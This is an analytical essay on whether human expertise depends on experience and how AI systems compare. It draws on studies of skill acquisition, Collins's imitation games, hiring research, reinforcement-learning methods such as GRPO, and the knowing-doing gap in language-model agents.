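A novice driver follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of an engine working too hard. There are soon too many cues to attend to, so a competent driver chooses a plan that determines which ones matter, and ignores the rest. Because she chose the plan, she begins to care how it turns out. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

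This resembles what Klein found in his fire officers, who seldom compared options. Several researchers think the Dreyfus model leaves out too much. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that strong chess players search ahead through possible moves as well as recognising patterns, and that the model badly underestimates the searching. Others, including the philosopher Barbara Montero, think that experts often think consciously as they perform. Rousse and Scapini answer that experts return to slow, effortful thinking when they want to improve or when a situation is new. That makes the model easier to believe, but it also means that intuition explains least about the difficult cases, where people most want an expert.

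Hubert Dreyfus used this picture of skill to argue that computers would never match human experts, and he became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) partly defends him. Dreyfus believed that grandmasters see the board as a whole, whereas a program has to calculate moves and replies, which multiply so fast that no computer could follow them all to the end of the game. Both beliefs were reasonable, but it turned out that a program could beat anybody if it looked only a little further ahead than earlier ones and scored the positions it reached fairly well. Later programs got even better by playing millions of games against themselves.

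Dreyfus seems to have been roughly right about how grandmasters play, and wrong to assume that a machine would have to play the same way. Anyone who infers what a machine can do from how people acquire a skill risks the same mistake. But he was right that programmers would make little progress by writing down experts' rules. The systems that later became fluent in ordinary language learned from examples, and what they learned is about as hard to state as a grandmaster's intuition.

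Rousse and Scapini accept that generative AI lets beginners produce work that used to take years of training. They compare it to a lift that takes people past the floors where they would have learned the job. Their main case is an accountant they call Maya, whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in software she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it didn't work. She did better when she asked ChatGPT for the steps and checked each result against her own spreadsheets. By checking, she noticed that the program sometimes gave figures for the whole year when she had asked for particular days. When she could not work out how to organise the data, a financial controller she had met in a WhatsApp group showed her how he did it.

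They conclude that human experts will increasingly direct and check work they could not have done themselves, and they worry that companies which stop hiring juniors will run out of people able to do this. Maya's experience clearly helped her, but hers is a single case from one author's consulting work. She could check the answers because the correct figures were already in her spreadsheets, and a program with access to them could have made the same comparison. It is less clear what she would have done with a question she could not answer from her records.

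### Talking like a physicist

Collins offers a better test of what people can learn without doing the work, because he tried it himself. Starting in the 1970s, he studied the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but he found he could discuss their work with them in technical detail.

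Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its members do, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. He argues that interactional expertise is more than good imitation because it allows a person to make sound technical judgements. Managers of large scientific projects rely on it when they choose between technologies they have never built, as do scientists when they review papers in specialities close to their own.

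In the original test, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Collins (2016) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven of them could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, so the test did not cover what Collins was worst at.

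Collins repeated the test in 2015, after several years of seeing much less of the physicists. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked answers to eight questions out of 32, without knowing who had written them. Three other physicists in the field scored 27 on average, and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department scored 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work scored 17. Training in physics and working in the same department had not made up for lack of contact with the field. Two social scientists with no such background, who marked the same answers, could barely tell the experts from the others and gave every group between 17 and 20.

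The groups were small, but the results count against the view that understanding a field requires doing its work. Collins does not think they support the same conclusion about language models, because he got his expertise by talking to people. But he also read a lot, and his tests cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of conversation. That would require testing someone who has read everything in the field and never met anyone in it, a description that no human fits but a language model nearly does.

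Collins also found that such expertise fades. One question was about why a detector would be built underground. He was sure the physicists had answered it wrongly, because he remembered that the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered much more. A language model with fixed weights can go out of date in the same way. In Collins's case, though, reading would have been enough to keep him up to date, since he quotes a 2011 paper that gives the newer explanation.

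He found his knowledge of the people harder to replace. When the physicists detected their first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 of them over two days and knew only about 20 of the senders. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing who tended to be careful and who got carried away, he often could not tell how seriously to take a message.

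### The fringe paper

Physicists use this kind of knowledge to decide what not to read. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility, published a paper in which he claimed new evidence for them. Collins asked physicists in the field what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Nearly 20 years later, the program that screened submissions to the main online physics archive passed it easily.

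Collins and Thorne discuss a similar case, in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university professor. It argued that the standard type of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum, was seriously flawed. One physicist called the paper professionally done and clearly written, but they all decided not to look into it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal. The author had achieved little in science, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and something about the style was wrong. The paper also looked like another attack on relativity, a type of paper they had long since stopped taking seriously. Collins added his own reason, that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

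Collins and Thorne argue that judgements like these depend on collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up mostly by talking in small groups that language models cannot join. But they did not test whether the paper would fool a language model. Some of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's record and who cites the journal, are easy to check with a search engine, and a model might learn the style of fringe papers from the many online. Innovation is a more serious difficulty. As Collins and Thorne point out, a system that ignores whatever looks unusual will also ignore the next Einstein. One of the physicists said he knew he was taking that risk.

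In April 2025, they gave the models two prompts on other subjects. One asked whether vaccines cause autism. Nearly 20 models all answered that they do not, as expected on a question that published research has settled. The other was a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining one. She should switch, because her first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, which leaves a two-in-three chance that the car is in the remaining box. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

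A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol. If so, she should keep her first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing a goat. All 20 models told her to switch, and none considered that she might want the goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted raised that possibility. The models included ChatGPT 4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude.

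The comparison favours the people. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to them before giving them the new version, which was a strong hint that the apocalypse mattered. They also left out four of the people's 14 replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued about the original solution, but kept the answers of models that never mentioned the apocalypse. Even so, ten out of 14 is much better than none out of 20, and the models did seem to answer the famous puzzle without taking the details of the new version into account.

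Collins and Thorne infer that models seem to improve because people write more, and that the models do not reason any better. In 2023 ChatGPT still advised a contestant to switch when the boxes had glass doors and she could see the car. About a year later it got this right, and they think it had learned from discussions of the mistake or that its developers had corrected it by hand. They expect the same to happen with the apocalypse puzzle. This makes their explanation hard to test with any puzzle they have published. A better test would give older and newer models a large set of new puzzles that had been kept secret. If Collins and Thorne are right, the newer models should do no better. One of their own results already counts against them, because ChatGPT perfectly handled a version Collins invented in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and they admit that they do not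 know how.

Their conclusion that models fail at questions nobody has discussed in writing is too strong. Collins makes a narrower claim in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, which appeared a few days after OpenAI reported that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people could not make, when they work in a "closed space" with fixed rules or clean data, but he denies that they can when scientists have yet to agree on what counts as data. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but did so from figures that people had already tidied up. This position is more defensible, and it moves the argument from whether a question is new to whether anyone can check the answer.

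### A body, a community and something at stake

People who think that expertise requires taking part in a practice disagree about which aspect of it matters. Dreyfus thought it was having a body, and argued that computers could not be intelligent unless they could move around and experience the world as people do. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was severely disabled from birth and had learned about the world largely from conversation, but she spoke fluently. Dreyfus's side answered that even she had a body with a front and a back.

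Collins agrees with Lenat that an individual can do without most of a normal body. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a community could not develop a language of tennis if none of its members had the body to play it, but that a member who has never played can learn the language from those who do. In tests where judges questioned blind and sighted people, the blind passed as sighted 86% of the time and the sighted passed as blind 13% of the time. Blind people spend their lives listening to sighted people talk, but few sighted people spend theirs listening to blind people. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, admit that they had expected the blind participants to do worse. They also admit that Sacks's account of Madeleine is not a reliable source, because he wrote it for another purpose.

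A body may not be necessary for talking about a field or judging other people's work in it, as long as somebody with a body has described what there is to see. The nurses who could recognise infections in newborn babies had to look at the babies before anybody could write down the signs. Performing surgery, however, requires hands or something that does the same job.

Collins thinks computers lack a community. Members of a community tell one another things they have not written down, teach newcomers whom to believe, and keep one another up to date. These exchanges can matter a great deal, but computers miss them partly because they lack access. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists so that it could learn from their conversations, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and they warn that a model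 that learned from everybody's conversations would have no way to exclude cranks. These difficulties are serious, but a company could remove part of the problem by letting a model read its messages and follow its meetings. Collins has also had to revise his ideas about what a machine can learn without belonging to a community, since in 2016 he called fluent speech a "distant dream" for computers.

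The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that judgement requires having something at stake. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls what computers do "reckoning", which includes calculating and finding patterns, however impressive. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A doctor whose patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest will examine the patient again, because she cares about the patient rather than the numbers. Smith does not claim that no machine could ever be like this, but he thinks that today's AI methods will not produce one. If judgement simply means choosing well when nothing settles which option is right, a machine could have it without caring about anything.

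Early chatbots gave Smith's view some support. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist, as far as he could tell, one had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, and two were other people's books with their titles slightly changed. The answer was as fluent as a correct one. A scholar has a reason to check, because she knows she would lose her reputation if she made up books.

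But a reason to check helps only someone who can check. Stockbrokers can lose their jobs and their own money, yet Shanteau still listed experienced ones among the poor performers. Personal stakes may make a skilled person more careful, and they give other people someone to hold responsible, but they do not seem to produce the skill.

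## The view that intelligence and broad knowledge can replace experience

Experience might matter only because it supplies information. A doctor learns from her patients what tends to happen after a treatment, and someone else could learn the same thing by reading her notes. If experience has no other value, a system that has read enough and reasons well enough does not need experience of its own, and experienced people will not outperform it for long.

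### Other people's outcomes

An executive who makes four acquisitions a year would need about 190 years to detect that deals showing a certain sign succeed 60% of the time and other deals 50%, because that takes about 770 cases. But 200 companies acquiring at that rate would make 800 deals a year. If about half the deals showed the sign, someone who knew all the outcomes could detect the difference from a single year's deals, after waiting a few years for the results. Ten years of deals would provide 8,000 cases, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points.

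Company reports, court judgments and medical case reports describe the outcomes of millions of decisions, and a language model has read far more of them than any person could. Simple formulas fitted to recorded outcomes have often beaten experienced clinicians, so it is reasonable to hope that such records could replace experience. But pretraining teaches a model to predict the next words of an article, not to estimate how often takeovers succeed. Learning to predict the text well should help a model estimate the success rate, but it doesn't mean that the model has in effect counted the cases. A capable model could count them explicitly by going through 800 reports one at a time.

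Pooling also assumes that a founder matters about as much in a cement company as in a software company. The executive has few cases, but they probably all come from his own industry.

Published cases also overrepresent success, because companies announce their successes, while many failures appear only as a line in the accounts. This does not always prevent readers from learning what makes success more likely. Suppose that the founder leaves after 100 takeovers, of which 50 succeed, and stays after another 100, of which 60 succeed. Writers cover every success but only one failure in five in each group. The published record then contains 50 successes and 10 failures in the first group, and 60 successes and 8 failures in the second. A reader will greatly overestimate how often takeovers succeed, but she can still see that it helps if the founder stays. The odds of success are one and a half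 times as high when the founder stays, in both the full record and the published one.

The lesson is wrong when the chance of publication depends on the sign, such as a founder's departure, as well as the result. A founder's angry departure makes a good story. If journalists cover every failure that follows a departure but only one in five other failures, the published success rates are 50% with a departure and 88% without. This makes the founder seem almost four times as important as he is. A clever reader would suspect the bias and discount the figures, but she could not tell by how much without finding out how many failures went unreported.

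### Ability and years in the job

Research on hiring seems to favour intelligence over experience. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of studies of how well employers can predict which applicants will do well. Scores on tests of general mental ability had a correlation of 0.51 with job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating, compared with 0.18 for years of experience in the same or a similar job.

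If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher-scoring of two random applicants will be the better worker about 67% of the time. The applicant with more years of experience will be the better worker about 56% of the time. Ability predicted performance better in complex work, with a correlation of 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 in completely unskilled ones.

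The correlation of 0.51 is probably too high. When an employer hires people for their high test scores, their scores are fairly similar, so the test seems to predict less among them than it would among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this adjustment was too large. Researchers had based its size on studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, but most studies tested existing employees who had been hired in some other way, such as by interview.

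If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired falls by 40%. If it instead chooses them by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread usually falls by no more than 10%.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same team (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues), reports revised correlations with job performance of 0.31 for mental ability and 0.07 for years of experience. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.22 for ability, based only on studies from this century, which covered 40,740 people. At that level, the higher-scoring of two applicants is the better worker about 57% of the time.

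*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* disputes the lower figures. It argues that a large adjustment may be right after all, because employers have long used ability tests in hiring, and that the revised estimate does not allow for the complexity of the job. The second objection matters here because most of the jobs in which people argue about AI expertise are complex.

On all these estimates, ability predicts performance better than years of experience do. But Bet On It's *Work Experience and Job Performance*, summarising a 1995 review, points out that years are a crude measure. A surgeon with ten years' service may have done a particular operation 2,000 times or 20 times. The workers in Schmidt and Hunter's data ranged from those with less than six months' experience to those with more than 30 years'. In jobs of medium complexity, performance rose steadily for about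 five years and then levelled off. Among people with up to five years in the job, experience correlated at 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.47 with performance on a practical test.

So the low overall figure partly reflects how little workers with 10 years' experience differ from those with 20. A language model that has never done the job is more like someone on her first day, and experience seems to help most in the first few years.

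Schmidt and Hunter also suggest that ability helps because able people learn a job faster and learn more of it, which makes them better at it. The direct effect of ability was only about a fifth as large as its effect through job knowledge in jobs without supervisory duties, and about half as large in supervisory jobs. A clever person who has not yet learned the job therefore has only a small part of the advantage that the correlation between ability and performance suggests.

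Someone who thinks reading is enough can reply that a model already has the job knowledge. Job knowledge tests, which are usually written, predict performance better than ability does, with a correlation of 0.40 in Sackett and colleagues' revised figures. A written test can cover only what somebody has put into words, so a good deal of useful job knowledge must be available in words. This is a fair point, but people who pass such tests have often learned the answers at work, where they also picked up other things. Their scores may partly reflect those other things, which a model could lack even if it got the same score from books.

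If intelligence could replace experience, able people should gain less from time in the job than others do, because they would have less left to learn. Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, a forum summary of a study of 31 military occupations, reports that the link between test scores and measured performance was mostly the same at all levels of experience. In many of the jobs, time in service predicted performance better than test scores did. Able recruits seem to start and stay ahead, but they still improve with practice about as much as others do.

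These studies compare people with one another. A model may have more knowledge but less experience than any recruit, so the results are only a rough guide to how it would perform.

### Working it out instead of trying it

Reasoning can sometimes take the place of trial and error. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear without first building and testing several. Some laser builders copied a successful group's raised capacitor without knowing why it worked, but someone with a good enough grasp of electricity might have suspected from the circuit diagram that the length of the wire mattered.

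Reasoning also helps people learn from records. An analyst who tests 100 useless signs of a good takeover, at the usual 5% significance level, can expect about five to look useful by chance. If she understands the business, she can discard the ones that make no sense. She might also think of a better sign, such as whether the biggest customers deal with the founder personally.

But reasoning from good knowledge can still lead to the wrong answer. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial then found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The doctors' reasoning was sensible, and a more intelligent doctor with the same information might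 well have prescribed the same drugs.

### Finding the rules in what experts do

Experts often cannot explain what they do, so their writing may leave out some of their best methods. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model could recover what was missing from the experts' behaviour. They used real online maths lessons with primary-school children, each cut off just after the child made a mistake. In one, a novice tutor said that Mike had four cookies and ate three, and the child answered that he had ten left. The tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked later what she would have said, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

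Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations, with both replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead the child to notice the mistake. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each of them one of several kinds of guidance or none, and had them reply to five new mistakes. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

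Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With a three-step framework that earlier researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors, they scored 0.43 below. With GPT-4o's eight steps, they scored 0.09 above, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, and novices who used it scored 0.48 below the experts. So the model's general knowledge was about as helpful as what experts had said in interviews, and only the guidance that drew on new evidence of the experts' behaviour did better.

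When Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, extracted rules from the conversations and used them to write its own replies, the rules gave no clear benefit, and the experts' framework worked better. Newer Claude models did well, which fits the idea that a more intelligent system can get more out of the same records.

Even so, it is doubtful that much of this was hidden knowledge. Compared with the experts' framework, GPT-4o's steps made the novices' replies more caring but not clearly more useful. About 60% of the replies written with GPT-4o's steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Experienced teachers can surely explain that one should encourage children, and the experts' framework did mention encouragement, but only as one of many strategies.

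The form of the advice seems to have mattered a lot. When GPT-4o was given the same conversations but limited to three steps, the novices scored 0.46 below the experts, no better than with the experts' framework. Eight plain instructions may be easier to follow than a list of options to choose from.

The scoring is also a weakness. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether a child learned more from one reply than from another. The study makes it more plausible that a model can learn unwritten habits from records of people at work, but it does not show whether those habits are what made the experts good.

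### Agreeing with economists

Models should be able to learn economists' opinions more easily than tutors', because economists publish theirs. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models on 885 propositions that panels of leading economists had voted on between 2011 and early 2026. The five possible answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model picked the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time. Individual economists picked it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models picked it more often than that.

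The models did worse on propositions that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise is often an illusion, because it depends on how thoroughly the training text covers a question and not on real economic reasoning. Their results do not establish this, because when economists are divided, fewer of them hold the most common answer, so another economist would also match it less often.

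A better test is whether a model does worse on propositions that appeared after its training data ended, since it cannot have read any discussion of them. Gürdal and Torul tried this with two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a step on the five-step scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not clearly change. If memory fully explained the models' accuracy, both should have got worse.

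The study also doesn't show whether the economists or the models were right. If most economists are wrong about something, a model that reasons better than they do would agree with them less. Most of the models answered without the extended reasoning that newer systems can use, so the test probably understates what they could do.

The models agreed with each other more often than the economists did, which counts against relying on reading alone. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69% of the propositions, and two economists to 39%. On the most disputed propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Economists have worked in different places and on different problems, while the models have probably read much the same text. If that text is misleading, the models are likely to be wrong together, and asking a second model will help less than asking a second economist.

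### Which gaps intelligence could close

People seldom write down what everyone in their job already knows. A nurse's notes may record that she gave a tablet at one o'clock but not that she waited until the patient had eaten. A model that knows the drug irritates an empty stomach could work out why she gave it then. More intelligence should help fill gaps like this, where the missing detail follows from published information. It should also help where experts' actions have left a record that nobody has studied closely, if the model has access to it.

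Nobody could deduce local facts from medical books. For example, a hospital's pharmacy might close at five on Fridays, or a patient's daughter might be the only person who can get him to take his tablets. One sentence in the model's context would be enough to convey such a fact, but the staff may not think to mention it. An intelligent newcomer on the ward would ask, and a more capable model should be better at knowing what to ask, but it would still depend on somebody for the answer.

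Unreported failures are harder to correct for, because often no one person knows about them all. A model can warn that the published success rate is too high, but to correct the rate, someone would have to check the files of the companies that failed, if those files still exist. When nobody has tried a treatment or a business plan, there is no record to find, and someone has to try it to find out whether it works, as with the heart drugs.

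## The view that AI systems can gain experience of their own

If the only way to find out whether something works is to try it, an AI system could try some things itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will come to learn mostly this way and will surpass people as a result. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work at Google DeepMind on programs that taught themselves board games.

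Silver and Sutton think that learning only from people limits how capable an AI system can become. A model that imitates experts can become competent at what they do, but human writing doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Ratings have a similar limit, because an expert who scores advice before anyone has followed it may mark down a strategy that is better than the expert realises. They want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened. A chef who reads a cake recipe and approves of it has only made a prediction, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward.

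They also imagine training a system on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events as the actions of spirits, and reading more of the same texts would not correct the mistake. People got past such beliefs by forming hypotheses and running experiments.

Imitating experts may not limit a model to their level of skill. Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients better than the clinicians they imitated because the formulas were more consistent, and a model can combine facts that no single person knows. But imitation provides no way to detect an error that all the experts share. A model trained on everything cardiologists wrote in the early 1980s would probably have recommended the heart drugs that later proved harmful.

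One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. It played against itself, at first almost at random, and chose each move by searching through possible continuations. After each game, the training procedure adjusted a neural network to predict which moves the search had preferred and which side had won. The search used this network, so it improved as the network did. After millions of games, AlphaZero was stronger than any human player and had found strategies that changed how people play.

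AlphaZero learned in about as kind an environment as possible. The result of a game was never wrong, losing did no harm, and the practice games had the same rules as the real ones. Silver and Sutton admit that programs of this type did not progress from simulated problems with one exact score to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. They expect systems that combine this kind of learning with the breadth of language models to do better. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another hundred million by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

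### Eight attempts at one problem

Language models can learn from checkable tasks by a method called group relative policy optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model without first showing it worked examples. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to answer as it did in the better attempts.

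Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, so the mean score is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The method gives each answer an "advantage", which is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation:

right answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

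wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training procedure then changes the weights so that each word of the two right answers becomes slightly more likely in that context, and each word of the six wrong answers slightly less likely. The size of the advantage, 1.73 for each right answer and 0.58 for each wrong one, determines how strongly that answer affects the weights. The two right answers together balance the six wrong ones, so a rare success counts for more than a common failure.

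Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, even words in a pointless detour within a correct answer. But over thousands of problems, pointless detours should appear in wrong answers too, so their effects should mostly cancel out.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the standard deviation also sets how much the model learns from a problem. If k of G answers are right, the size of the change is proportional to:

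√(k(G − k)) / G

With eight attempts, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 when four are right, 0.43 when two are right and 0.33 when one is right. It is zero when all eight fail or all eight succeed, because every score then equals the mean. No answer has an advantage, so the model learns nothing.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts. More attempts help, but they take more computation. To get 95% of the learning possible from a very large group, a model needs 11 attempts at a problem it solves half the time and 69 at a problem it solves 5% of the time.

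Other formulas let a model learn something from failure alone. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every wrong answer −1 whatever the others scored, so that even if eight answers all fail, the model becomes less likely to repeat them. But there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, and ruling out eight of them may not help much. In practice, the model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably, and its first success usually comes from pretraining on human text.

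### How this compares with human experience

Training on maths problems easily meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

It also lets the model start again from exactly the same position, which no person can do. The model gets a score for all eight of its answers, whereas a manager never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done. So where a task can be repeated and scored, a model's experience may be better than a person's. But models do seem to need much more experience, since no mathematician writes even a tiny fraction of a hundred million proofs.

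A model could write eight treatment plans for one patient, but the hospital can follow only one of them. If the result arrives in a year, the model has no score to learn from until then.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Ryle's weak chess player could memorise every tip and still play stupidly. Language models sometimes make the wrong move even after working out the right one, a failure researchers call the "knowing-doing gap".

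Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a standard problem about exploration. A player faces several buttons. Each pays a random amount around its own average, which the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Pressing only the best button so far may mean never finding a better one. A well-known rule deals with this by giving each button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

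average payout so far + C × √(log t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and C is a constant. The second part is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely pressed.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out the rule, do the calculation and then choose. Its working identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors, since the model had just written down the right choice.

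They then trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, using the payouts as the score. Both versions earned more. The smallest also tried more of the buttons, and tried many more when it got an extra point in training for each new one. The same type of training improved its play at noughts and crosses, raising its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.

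Schmied and colleagues conclude that training on outcomes narrows the knowing-doing gap. The models clearly made better decisions, but the results reported after training cover rewards and exploration, not how often a model acted on its own correct reasoning. The models could have improved by learning better habits largely unrelated to the reasoning they wrote down.

The habits may also be bad. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen models on the same sort of problem and tested them over 300 presses. The larger model earned an average of 0.79 per press before training and between 1.01 and 1.05 afterwards, depending on the kind of training. The standard rule earned 1.04. But the trained models were more likely to give up on the best button for good. The highest-earning version trained by reinforcement learning had abandoned it by press 150 in 6 of 64 runs,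 compared with 3 runs for the standard rule and none for the untrained model, though these numbers are small.

Chen and colleagues had rewarded this version for making the same choices as the standard rule, but it learned a slightly different rule. In calculating each button's bonus, it replaced t, the total number of presses, with the number of presses of that button. An unpressed button's bonus therefore stays the same, whereas under the standard rule it grows until the button is tried again. As a result, a few unlucky results can rule out a good button for ever. This is the "hot stove" effect, which also misleads managers. The model picked up the problem from practice, and it did not show in the model's average earnings.

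Training on outcomes can fail to improve other skills as well. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes training models on tasks where they had to ask for information before answering, including medical cases. Their scores rose, but their questions did not improve and sometimes got worse. A model that makes poor use of the information it receives will score about the same after a good question as after a bad one, so training on the score does little to improve its questions.

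### Does the gap remain in newer models?

Reasoning before acting helps a good deal. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two versions of a large Qwen model on tasks that required an outside tool, such as a search engine. It subtracts how often a model used the tool without recognising the need for it from how often the model recognised the need but didn't use the tool. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, the second version may make more errors than 2.0 suggests.

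Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which is a form of practice, but extra time to think can help even without further training. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one OpenAI model move through a small maze and compared the moves it chose before and after reasoning. They estimated what the model believed about its position and which positions it preferred, and then how much it lost by acting against those beliefs and preferences. Reasoning cut the loss from 0.467 to 0.268 with no change to the model's weights.

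The best evidence on recent models comes from Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They gave 18 systems thousands of situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and programming. They asked each system what to do next and also asked it factual questions about the situation. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, chose a correct action 88.4% of the time. In 85% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it had answered all the factual questions correctly, the highest share among the 18 systems.

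The share is high mainly because GPT-6.1 Sol seldom got the facts wrong, so it doesn't show that the gap is getting worse. GPT-6.1 Sol combined correct facts with a wrong action in 9.9% of all situations, compared with 15.3% for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate of the faster systems. Having the facts is also not enough to choose the right action. In the simulated households, giving one of the faster systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it true facts about the situation raised it by at most 5.

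Some of the remaining gap is easy to work around. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model can write a correct procedure but makes mistakes when following it, a computer can run the procedure instead. This would have solved the button problem, but it does not help with decisions for which nobody can write the procedure.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four models on a task closer to management. Each ran the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier came and went. The models identified between 84% and 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their costs were scored on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 is a statistical program given the same information as the models plus the true probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude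 Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so they would have done better to follow the simple rule, even though they had identified most of the problems.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the port was congested and then stopped ordering, because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the importer had nothing to sell for four weeks. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with so many precautions that it was still paying for them long after the canal reopened.

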